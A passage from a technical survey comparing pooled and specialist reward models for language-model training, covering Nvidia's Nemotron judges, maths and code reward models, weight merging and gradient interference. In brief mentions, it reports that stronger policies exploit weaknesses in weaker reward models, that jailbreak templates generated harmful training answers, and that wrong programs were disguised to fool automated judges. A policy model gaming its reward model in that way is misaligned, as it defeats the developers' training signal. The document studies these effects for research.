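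Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models adapt better to the different criteria in the subsets. This is plausible, because a model that writes out its reasoning can assess correctness for one prompt and readability for another. But the generative models started from a different base, a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model that Nvidia had derived from Llama 3.3 70B. A generative model trained from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored only 72.5 on RM-Bench and 53.4 on JudgeBench, the latter barely above chance. The reasoning base, as well as the written analysis, could therefore explain why the generative models tolerate pooled data.

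The training signal differed too. The generative model predicts a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking from 1 to 6, where 1 means that the first answer is much better. Its own reward during training is minus the total error in these three numbers:

$$R = -\big(|\hat{a}-a| + |\hat{b}-b| + |\hat{k}-k|\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the annotators' helpfulness scores for the two answers, $k$ is their ranking, and a hat marks the model's prediction. Output that breaks the required format loses a further 100 points. Suppose the annotators gave the answers 4 and 2 and ranked the pair 2. A model that predicts scores of 5 and 2 and a ranking of 1 gets a reward of −2, while one that predicts scores of 2 and 4 and a ranking of 5 gets −7.

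These scores refer to written levels of helpfulness, which gives them a common scale, whereas a Bradley–Terry model learns only the gaps between answers to the same prompt. The fixed levels may make it easier to combine domains in one reward model, although annotators in some domains can still apply them more strictly than annotators in others.

### The Nemotron 3 reward model

Nvidia kept the generative method and the pooled design for Nemotron 3. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a language model with 31.6 billion parameters, describes a much larger reward model. The developers built it from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 235 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO and the same form of reward, on three sources:

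- HelpSteer3
- a subset of 140,000 human preferences from Arena, limited to data that Nvidia could use commercially
- a synthetic safety blend

Each pair appears in both orders so that the reward model doesn't learn to favour one position. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal validation set rose steadily during training. These results compare the model only with its own earlier stages, so they don't show whether separate models would have done better.

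HelpSteer3 removed unsafe prompts, so the safety blend covers them. It pairs a chosen safe answer with a rejected harmful one when the prompt is harmful, and a chosen safe and helpful answer with a rejected unnecessary refusal when the prompt is harmless. The developers generated candidates with five open models and used prompt templates, including jailbreaks for the harmful answers, to produce many of the bad answers.

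This addresses a problem with Anthropic's early data, in which refusing was an easy way to score well on harmlessness. The reward model can't succeed on Nvidia's safety pairs by always preferring refusals, because half of the rule penalises them. These pairs put the boundary between helpfulness and safety in the training data, so one reward model can learn it. A separate safety model could learn from the same pairs, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* doesn't compare the two designs.

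In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the pooled reward model handles only part of the training. It scores responses to open-ended prompts, in a stage between two rounds of training with verifiable rewards. Test cases determine the reward for competition coding, and a program checks whether structured output follows its required format. For tool use, the verifier compares the final state of a simulated database with the correct one. Prompted language models judge long-document answers and some complicated instructions.

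Nvidia's system therefore has one trained preference model but many sources of reward. The preference model still scores responses to coding and STEM prompts, because the developers reused its training prompts to train the policy. On those prompts it can assess qualities that test cases miss, such as whether an explanation is clear. The HelpSteer3 coding labels take comments and style into account, so they suit this role better than they suit a benchmark of program correctness.

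*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training another Nvidia language model with the same data sources and the same kind of 235-billion-parameter judge. The main change was the number of answer pairs the judge compared.

### A larger judge and specialist teachers

By June 2026, Nvidia had moved to a stronger reward model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies had become better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. Nvidia therefore built a new generative reward model from the supervised fine-tuned version of Ultra and trained it on more data. Its stated reason was the reward model's strength, not the number of domains it covers. Because Nvidia changed the model's size and data together, it is unclear how much either change helped.

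If the input includes written principles, the Ultra judge scores both answers against each one and then overall, and only the overall scores count as the reward. Without principles, it judges general helpfulness and quality. The developers can respond to a newly discovered weakness by changing the principles, without retraining the judge.

This is similar to the domain-specific system prompts in InternLM2, but more flexible. One reward model could use a principle about readable code for one prompt and a principle about unnecessary refusals for another, whereas a specialist would have its criteria built into its weights. Something still has to select the principles, and a judge that lacks domain knowledge can apply them badly.

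Nvidia kept a shared judge for preferences but made its policies more specialised. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes more than ten teacher models for areas such as software engineering, search, chat and safety. Joint training on all tasks had left each domain with few examples per batch, which weakened its training signal. Nvidia trained each teacher separately, then trained one final policy to match the relevant teacher on each prompt. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the jointly trained policy scored 65.8%, the specialist teacher 72.5% and the final policy 71.7%.

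These results show that specialised training benefits policies, but not that specialist reward models are better. The software teacher learned from hidden tests and the chat teacher from the preference judge. The teachers also differed in their training examples and methods. For the instruction-following and factuality teacher, the developers combined its own rewards with general preference training to protect answer quality and prevent overfitting.

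In its October 2026 reports, Nvidia still gives different tasks different sources of reward, but it reuses one preference judge across language models. In the joint training stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), each sample goes to the verifier or reward model for its task. The later reasoning teacher gets its coding rewards from tests, while a general-purpose language model checks its maths and science answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), the report on a compressed model for personal computers, describes reusing the Nemotron 3 Ultra judge for preference training.

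## Reward models built only for mathematics or code

Nvidia's code specialist learned from human preferences and did badly on tests of program correctness. Most developers of dedicated maths and code reward models take their labels from checked answers instead. Several of these models clearly beat the general reward models available at the time at picking correct answers. But nearly all the comparisons use released models, so they have the same weakness as the leaderboards.

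### Labels from checked answers

Qwen2.5-Math-RM is a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters from Alibaba. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting 618,000 maths problems in English and Chinese and sampling six solutions to each from the team's own maths models. The team labelled a solution positive if its final answer was correct and negative otherwise, and dropped problems whose six solutions were all right or all wrong.

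If $k$ of the six solutions are correct, each correct one forms a pair with each wrong one, giving $k(6-k)$ pairs. The loss on the problem is the average Bradley–Terry loss over those pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k(6-k)} \sum_{\text{correct } i}\ \sum_{\text{wrong } j} \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_j\big)$$

*AceMath* (2024), Nvidia's report on a family of maths models, found that training a reward model on separate pairs of correct and wrong solutions took 3.7 times as long as training it on all of a problem's solutions together, for about the same accuracy. Two correct solutions and four wrong ones make eight pairs, but the model only has to score six solutions if it processes them together.

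These labels need a reference answer, which can be wrong. For AceMath-RM, the references came from GPT-4o-mini. Differences in notation also cause some wrong labels. The developers reduced this noise by scoring the solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-RM and sampling from the highest-scoring correct ones and the lowest-scoring wrong ones. This raised accuracy by only 0.3 points compared with random sampling.

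For code, the labels can come from running tests. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write about 20 tests for each Python question, then discarded every test that a stronger coding model's solution failed. In each preference pair, the better program passes more than 80% of the remaining tests, and the worse one passes some but has a pass rate more than 40 percentage points lower. This gave about 300,000 pairs for AceCodeRM without human annotators.

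A checked label records only whether the result is correct, while a human preference can also reflect clarity, length and style. Two correct solutions never form a pair, so the reward model doesn't learn which one explains the problem better. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labelled correct. Checked labels use the same criterion as most maths and coding benchmarks, unlike the labels in HelpSteer3's code subset.

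The trained model is useful on new problems that have no reference answer or tests. Where a reference exists, a developer can use both signals. In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues combined the reward model's score $r_m$ with a verifier's result $r_v$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

Correct answers get a reward between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0. The reward model therefore can't rank a wrong answer above a correct one and only ranks answers within each of these two groups.

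### Maths specialists against general reward models

*AceMath* compares reward models in a best-of-8 test on seven maths datasets. Eight language models each generated eight solutions per problem, and each reward model chose from random sets of eight drawn from those 64. All the reward models used the same pool of solutions, but they differed in base model, training data and size.

| Method | Kind of reward model | Accuracy |
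|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | General | 61.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | General | 62.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | General | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | General | 62.8 |
| Most common answer among the eight | None | 65.0 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Maths | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Maths | 68.5 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | Maths | 69.5 |
| A correct solution whenever there is one | None | 77.2 |

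The smaller AceMath model beats the best general one by 4.6 points with about a quarter of the parameters, so size can't explain its lead. All four general models do worse than majority voting, which simply takes the most common final answer. (Voting uses the agreement among the eight solutions, which a reward model that scores them one at a time can't see.)

Half of Skywork-Reward's training data is maths, so a shortage of maths data in the general models isn't an obvious explanation either. But its whole collection has only about 80,000 pairs, while AceMath-RM trained on 356,000 problems with six solutions each. AceMath-RM also started from a language model tuned for maths. A version built on another maths model scored about half a point lower, but the developers report no comparable run from a general model, so how much the maths base helped is unknown.

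The advantage of the maths specialists also depends on the test. On the maths part of the original RewardBench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 96.9%, ahead of AceMath-7B-RM at 92.6%. RewardMATH uses the same 500 problems but puts one correct solution against nine wrong ones, all written by language models. There Skywork's accuracy falls to 22.2% and AceMath's to 57.8%, compared with 10% for random choice. If the nine comparisons were independent, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 85% and 94% on a single pair.

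Specialists also help less when the policy is stronger. Yang and colleagues compared best-of-8 selection by Qwen2.5-Math-RM with majority voting on their own policies. Best-of-8 beat voting by 3.9 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 2.7 with the 7-billion and 0.6 with the 72-billion. On a set of multiple-choice science and maths questions, the largest policy scored 80.1% with best-of-8 and 84.9% with voting.

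### How much of the code gain comes from the base model

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test for code. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 programs per problem, each reward model picked one, and the score was the average over several coding benchmarks. They also trained a version of AceCodeRM from Llama instead of Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained on much more code.

| Reward model | Base model | Best-of-16 accuracy |
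|---|---|---|
| None (the policy's single most likely answer) | None | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | 42.5 |
| AceCodeRM, Llama version | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.7 |

AceCodeRM-7B leads the Llama-based Skywork model by 6.6 points, but by only 0.5 points when both use the same base model. Most of the apparent effect of code-only preference data therefore comes with the change of base model. The base model also generated the training programs, so changing it may have changed the preference pairs too.

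Label quality also mattered, since leaving out the step that removed bad tests lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 45.2%. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the programs, the Llama version of AceCodeRM scored 54.0%, below the 55.2% that Qwen2.5-Coder achieved without a reward model.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues didn't train a pooled reward model built on Qwen2.5-Coder. Such a model would show whether code needs a separate reward model or just a base model trained on more code.

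### Code quality beyond correctness

Working code can still be slow, hard to read or insecure. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built a benchmark of 8,866 code pairs covering five criteria and eight programming languages. They also released Themis-CodePreference, a training set of more than 350,000 pairs. The largest part comes from changes to public GitHub projects, where the new version of a file is better than the old one on one criterion. Other pairs come from measured running times and from correct programs into which a language model inserted bugs.

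The Themis reward models were trained from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, first on about 110,000 mostly general pairs and then on the code pairs. A system prompt tells the model which criterion to apply. The table gives accuracy on the paper's benchmark, where random choice scores 50%.

| Reward model | Kind | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-8B | Code | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
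| CodeScaler-8B | Code | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | Code | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | Maths | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Maths | 79.9 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 55.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | General | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Athene-RM-70B | General | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |

AceCodeRM beat the general models of early 2025, but the newer Skywork model beats it on every criterion, including correctness. CodeScaler, a 2026 code specialist, matches Skywork on correctness but trails it on speed, readability and security. A specialist's lead may therefore last only until the next strong general model is released.

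Themis beats Skywork by 4.5 points on correctness and by 11 to 20 points on the other criteria. Both models have the same base and size, and Skywork trained on far more pairs, so the kind of training data is the likely cause of the lead. Some of the lead depends on how closely the tests resemble that data. On correctness pairs from GitHub changes, which the team collected in the same way for training and testing, Themis scores 89.3% and Skywork 77.5%. On HumanEvalPack and DebugEval, which have no matching training data, Skywork is slightly ahead and both models score above 97%.

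The result for speed is stronger. On EvalPerf, a set of 212 model-written pairs with no matching training set, Themis scores 82.6% and Skywork 70.8%, a gap of nearly four standard errors by the earlier rule of thumb. On 128 maintainability pairs from another outside source, Themis scores 60.9% and Skywork 54.7%, a gap too small to be conclusive.

Paul and colleagues also tested ranking, which is closer to best-of-N. They had each reward model rank 40 programs per competition problem and measured how well its top ten captured the fully correct ones. Themis-RM-8B and CodeScaler-8B scored about 95 in C++, Java and Python, Skywork about 91, and AceCodeRM-7B 32 to 35. When they disguised wrong programs with tricks that fool automated judges, Themis kept an accuracy of 72% to 75%, while Skywork's fell to about 57%.

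### Specialists within code

The five criteria allow a small comparison of pooling and specialisation within one domain. Paul and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on each criterion's pairs and another on all the pairs together, using the same base model and method. They also trained a pooled model without system prompts.

| Criterion | Its own specialist | Pooled, no criterion prompt | Pooled, with criterion prompt |
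|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.3 | 90.6 | 91.8 |
| Speed | 82.7 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Memory | 83.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Readability | 71.1 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Security | 87.3 | 91.9 | 93.3 |

The prompted pooled model outperforms the specialists on all five criteria. Its prompt has to specify which criterion applies, but a router would need that information too. Without prompts, the pooled model does worse than the specialists only on speed. Its largest gains are on memory and readability, although the experiment can't separate the effect of more pairs from that of more varied pairs.

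A test across programming languages holds the number of pairs fixed at 50,000. A model trained only on Python scores 86.0% on Python, compared with 85.2% for one trained on all eight languages, but on C it scores 72.1%, compared with 84.6% for the mixed model. A Java-only model also beats the mixed one on Java by less than a point. With the full training data, Themis-RM-8B scores between 88% and 93% in every language and always leads Skywork, by 5 points in C and 11 in Python. The mix of the five criteria differs by language, so these scores don't measure knowledge of the languages alone.

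### Accuracy outside the home domain

Maths training seems to carry over to code, but mainly for correctness. AceMath-72B-RM is not a code model, yet it ranks 84.8% of correctness pairs correctly on the Themis benchmark. On memory and security, it is close to chance. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split in *RM-OPD*. After they trained a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model only on maths, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.8% to 91.6% for code but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% for safety.

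Code specialists vary much more on general tests. On RewardBench 2, which has no code domain, CodeScaler-8B scores 76.5%, almost the same as the Skywork model at 76.9%, so narrow training doesn't always make a reward model much worse at other work. Themis-RM-8B scores 65.9% and AceCodeRM-7B 63.2%. Themis never had Skywork's millions of general preference pairs, so forgetting may not explain all of its deficit. On JudgeBench, Themis is 2 points ahead of Skywork.

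Paul and colleagues also report a score of 22.7% for AceCodeRM-7B on the original RewardBench, far below chance. This is hard to reconcile with its scores on the other two benchmarks, and a fault in the test set-up is more likely than the model failing completely outside code.

### Models that score each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than only the solution as a whole. To compare complete solutions, a developer combines the step scores, for example by taking the lowest.

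On maths, scoring each step brings only a small gain in best-of-N. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports 69.3% for a 72-billion-parameter process model and 68.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-RM when each chooses among eight answers from the same policy. Maths-only process models remain competitive on maths. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a Qwen2.5-Math process model averages 74.1% on a maths benchmark, against 74.4% for the paper's new method.

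*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models in other subjects, using about 150 multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 solutions per question, and each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the process model's scores. The table gives the gain in points over an unweighted vote for two maths-only models.

| Subject | Unweighted vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
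|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Under weighted voting, the maths-only models helped little outside subjects that use maths, but they did almost no harm, because uninformative scores leave the result close to a plain vote. Under best-of-N, where the highest score alone decides the answer, they did not beat plain voting even in subjects close to maths.

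VersaPRM is a maths process reward model trained further on 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. Llama 3.1 70B, given the correct answer, marked the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the labels were right. In their headline comparison, VersaPRM beat voting by 7.9 points on law, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM beat it by 1.3. With 145 law questions, the 6.6-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. VersaPRM had also trained on other questions from the same benchmark.

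Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment to rule out familiarity with the format as the explanation. They trained two versions of the same starting model, one on only the maths part of their data and the other on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The mixed version did better outside maths and slightly better on maths too. The number of examples and the question format were the same, so the variety of subjects must account for the difference.

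The base model also mattered. Starting from a Qwen maths model gave worse results than starting from Llama, which the researchers attribute to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. A specialised base can thus help a reward model in its own domain but limit what it learns from other domains.

### Merging domain skill into a general reward model

A developer can also add domain skill without collecting domain preferences or running a second reward model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, averaged the weights of a general reward model with those of a language model tuned for maths or code:

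$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{LM}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{RM}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{LM}}$ and $\theta_{\text{RM}}$ are the weights of the language model and the reward model, and $\lambda$ is the language model's share, set to 0.35 in the main tests. A weight that is 0.20 in the language model and 0.10 in the reward model becomes 0.135. The final scoring layer comes from the reward model unchanged. Both models must be trained from the same pretrained model, here Llama 2 7B.

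The first five columns below show accuracy on RewardBench. The last shows best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the same policy throughout.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Maths | Code | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 40.7 |
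| Merged with MAmmoTH (maths) | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 85.2 | 84.1 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 71.8 | 84.3 | Not reported |

Merging a maths model into the original model raised maths accuracy by 11 to 17 points and best-of-16 accuracy by about 5. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on Chat Hard and 1 on Safety. These drops are within noise, but the original model was already below chance in both sections, so the test could hardly reveal serious damage. With the code model, best-of-16 accuracy on short Python problems stayed at 17.2%.

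Merging in MetaMath raised code accuracy slightly more than merging in the code model did, so merging may add general reasoning ability as well as subject knowledge. Some of the maths gain may come from a preference for the format of RewardBench's correct answers. With a Mistral reward model, merging raised the RewardBench maths score from 55% to 85%, but best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 2.4 points.

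One merged model can serve both subjects. When Lin and colleagues gave a maths model and the code model a share of 0.2 each, the merged model scored 85.2% on maths and 83.0% on code. The method needs a small validation set to choose $\lambda$, and accuracy drops when the language model's share is too large. Lin and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models and used none of them in reinforcement learning.

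Merging several finished reward models is riskier. When Paul and colleagues merged their five single-criterion code models, the merged model averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for one model trained on all the pairs without criterion prompts. They suspect the five models had learned very different score scales. DogeRM avoids that problem because only one of the models it merges produces scores.

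## Specialists and a pooled model trained on the same data

Paul and colleagues found that one prompted pooled model beat five specialists within code. Specialists did better in two experiments that made a similar comparison across domains as different as maths and safety. *Tiny Reward Models* covers models with at most 400 million parameters, and RM-OPD, from October 2026, covers generative reward models with 7 billion.

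### Small specialists against an all-at-once model

For *Tiny Reward Models*, Sarah Pan trained reward models from ModernBERT, which has versions with 150 million and 400 million parameters. ModernBERT is a masked language model, meaning that it reads text in both directions and fills in blanked-out words. Here the text contains an instruction, both answers, and the sentence "The better option is choice" followed by a blank. The probabilities the model assigns to words in the blank determine which answer it picks.

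Pan trained specialists for chat, reasoning and safety at each size, then trained one 400-million-parameter "all-at-once" model on the combined data. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, with the Chat and Chat Hard categories merged.

| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One pooled model, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
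| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

At equal size, the specialists lead by 10.8 points on average. The sections have between 740 and 1,431 items, so sampling error can't explain gaps of 8 to 15 points. The last row compares models at roughly matched memory, because the three small specialists total 450 million parameters. They still beat the pooled model by 2.8 points on average, though they trail slightly on safety.

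The pooled model scored 8 points below the chat specialist on chat, even though about 65% of its 279,000 training pairs were chat pairs, so a shortage of chat data can't explain the gap. Interference could be the reason, but so could poor training settings. Pan searched separately for each model's learning rate, instruction wording and number of frozen layers, meaning layers that training leaves unchanged. The best chat specialist had 26 frozen layers, the reasoning specialist 12, the safety specialist 7 and the pooled model 5. The search also covered DoRA, a method that adjusts a model through small added matrices. Only the reasoning specialists ended up using it, and Pan reports large gains from it there. She left tests of the individual methods to future work, so the results can't separate the effect of dividing the data from the effect of tuning.

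The domains also overlap. Pan counts Anthropic's 161,000 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs as chat data, so the pooled model learned safety labels from both its chat pairs and its safety pairs. Conflicts between these two sets of labels may have contributed to the model's low scores.

Every model in the table sees both answers at once, so this setup favours neither design. However, it makes the scores hard to compare with the official leaderboard, where most reward models score each answer alone. It also limits how developers can use these models, because ranking eight answers by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, while a scalar model needs only eight scores.

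Pan also tried averaging the specialists' weights, but couldn't get one model that did well in every domain. (Lin and colleagues had more success with DogeRM, where only one of the merged models was a reward model.) *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with specialist language models. Averaging can break structures that a specialist depends on, so a gain in one domain often comes with a loss in another.

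### Three specialists and a pooled model at 7 billion parameters

Su and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with similar amounts of data from each domain: 25,000 maths pairs, 24,201 code pairs and 24,885 safety pairs. They used two base models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Each reward model reads two answers, writes a critique and picks one. They trained the models with GRPO, which rewarded verdicts that matched the label and applied a penalty for breaking the required format. The pooled model had the same base, pairs and reward as the specialists.

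The "RL Teacher" row in their results combines the scores of three specialists. The maths scores come from the maths specialist, the code scores from the code specialist and the safety scores from the safety specialist, so the row assumes oracle routing. The distilled model in the table below is a single model that learned from all three specialists, by a method explained later in this section.

| Base and test | Three specialists | Pooled model | Distilled model |
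|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek base, RM-Bench | 81.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek base, RewardBench | 91.7 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| DeepSeek base, RewardBench 2 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek base, JudgeBench | 75.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek base, all 16 test sets | 75.1 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen base, RM-Bench | 72.6 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen base, RewardBench | 92.0 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| Qwen base, RewardBench 2 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 69.1 |
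| Qwen base, JudgeBench | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen base, all 16 test sets | 77.4 | 71.5 | 75.4 |

(The scores cover only maths, code and safety, so they aren't comparable with the leaderboard averages. The RewardBench 2 rows cover maths and safety alone.)

The specialists beat the pooled model in every row. The largest gap is 12 points, on RewardBench 2 with the Qwen base. Most of that gap comes from maths, where the specialist scores 62.8% and the pooled model 47.0%, a difference of 29 problems out of 183. That is more than four standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons.

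The pooled Qwen model scored 57.8% on JudgeBench after training, about the same as the untrained base's 57.9%, while the specialists gained almost 12 points on the same questions. Severe interference could explain the pooled model's lack of improvement, but so could a badly tuned run. Su and colleagues list the settings only for the distilled model, so it is unclear how long the others trained. If each specialist trained for as many steps as the pooled model, the specialists together used three times as much compute.

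With the DeepSeek base, the two designs scored similarly on safety. The pooled model beat the safety specialist on three of the six safety test sets, and their averages differed by less than half a point.

### Maths accuracy as the pool grows

Su and colleagues also added training domains one at a time, using the DeepSeek base. Accuracy on RewardBench's 447 maths problems was 96.4% (431 correct) after training on maths alone, 94.0% (420) with code added, and 92.6% (414) with safety added as well. The first drop is about 2.4 standard errors and the second about one. Code accuracy rose at each step, from 91.6% to 93.4% to 93.8%.

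Averages over more tests give a less regular pattern. Each figure below is a mean over four test sets.

| Training data | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain's own specialist | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Maths only | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Maths and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Maths, code and safety | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |

The maths specialist and the maths-only model in the second row had the same base and domain, but their maths scores differ by 3 points. Su and colleagues don't explain why. The published averages imply that the 96.4% is the specialist's score, so part of the first drop on RewardBench may reflect the difference between the two runs. Adding code raised maths accuracy by 0.8 points over the maths-only model. The full pool scored 2.1 points below the maths-only model and about 5 below the specialist.

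Adding safety data lowered maths accuracy by about 3 points with either starting point. But the two maths-only runs also differ by about 3 points, which is as large as the specialists' average lead over the pooled model in this table. Running each design several times with different seeds would show how much of that lead is due to chance.

Oracle routing is a smaller concern here. The maths-only model scored about 5 points below the code specialist on code and 20 below the safety specialist on safety. If sending a prompt to the wrong specialist lowers the score by 13 points on average, the specialists would keep some of their 2.9-point lead until the router misdirected about 22% of prompts. Maths, code and safety prompts are easy to tell apart, and the classifier that Molavi and colleagues trained on similarly distinct domains had a far lower error rate.

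Specialists with narrower domains need a better router. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) compared safety classifiers specialised by type of threat with classifiers trained on every type. The best set of all-type classifiers performed slightly better with a 0.6-billion-parameter router, but the specialists performed better with a 4-billion-parameter one.

### How training on one domain affects another

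Su and colleagues explain interference through gradients. The gradient $g_d$ of domain $d$'s loss lists how steeply that loss rises with each of the model's weights. If $\lambda_d$ is the importance of domain $d$ in the pooled loss, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the model's weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_d \lambda_d\, g_d$$

For a small step, the change in domain $e$'s loss is approximately the inner product of $g_e$ with $\Delta\theta$. (An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results.) Substituting gives

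$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_e \approx -\eta\Big(\lambda_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d\neq e} \lambda_d \langle g_e, g_d\rangle\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is never negative, so training on a domain lowers its own loss. The other terms can be positive or negative. If two domains' gradients broadly agree, their inner product is positive, and training on each domain helps lower the other's loss. A negative inner product means that training on each domain slows the other's improvement, and domain $e$'s loss rises if the other terms add up to a large enough negative total.

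Take a model with only two weights, a maths gradient of $(2, 1)$ and a safety gradient of $(-4, 1)$. Lowering the second weight helps both domains, but they need opposite changes to the first. The squared lengths are 5 and 17, and the inner product is $-8 + 1 = -7$. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step has these effects:

| Importance of maths and safety | Change in maths loss | Change in safety loss |
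|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| 0 and 1 | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| 1 and 1 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| 2 and 1 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

When the two domains have equal weight, the total loss falls by 0.08 even though the model gets worse at maths. Doubling the weight on maths lets both losses fall, but more slowly than in two separate models. Any ratio of the maths weight to the other weight between 7/5 and 17/7 would also make both losses fall. With two domains, such a range always exists unless one of the gradients is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. To this approximation, a developer can usually keep one domain from getting worse by reweighting, though progress will be slower.

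When two domains rank the same two answers to a prompt in opposite orders, their labels produce exactly opposite gradients. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, built a dataset that comes close to this case. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions in the styles of an academic, a business manager, an entertainer and a poet, and each domain's labels favour the answer in its own style. A pooled model that isn't given the domain can't fit contradictory labels.

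General data helped the specialists. Those trained directly from LLaMA 7B averaged 77.9% accuracy, while those first trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs averaged 83.1%. A developer can therefore train on general data first and specialise afterwards.

Maths and safety prompts rarely conflict so directly, so reweighting might have helped the pooled model in the RM-OPD experiment, but Su and colleagues didn't report trying it. They also didn't include the domain or its criteria in the pooled model's prompts, although doing so improved the pooled models in InternLM2 and Themis. Their results therefore don't show how well a pooled model would have done with reweighting and such prompts.

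Evidence from policy models suggests that reweighting has limits. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) measured gradients while training a language model on maths and chat together, and found that the two domains' gradients conflicted and differed in size. Raising the share of maths data improved maths, but changing the proportions didn't remove the interference. Su and colleagues report no such measurements for their reward models, so gradient conflict is a plausible explanation that they haven't tested directly.

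They also blame the simplicity of the reward. GRPO gives every token in a judgement the same credit, so it fully reinforces a faulty critique that happens to reach the right verdict. But the specialists were trained with the same reward, so this weakness can't explain the gap by itself.

### Results from chat, images and video

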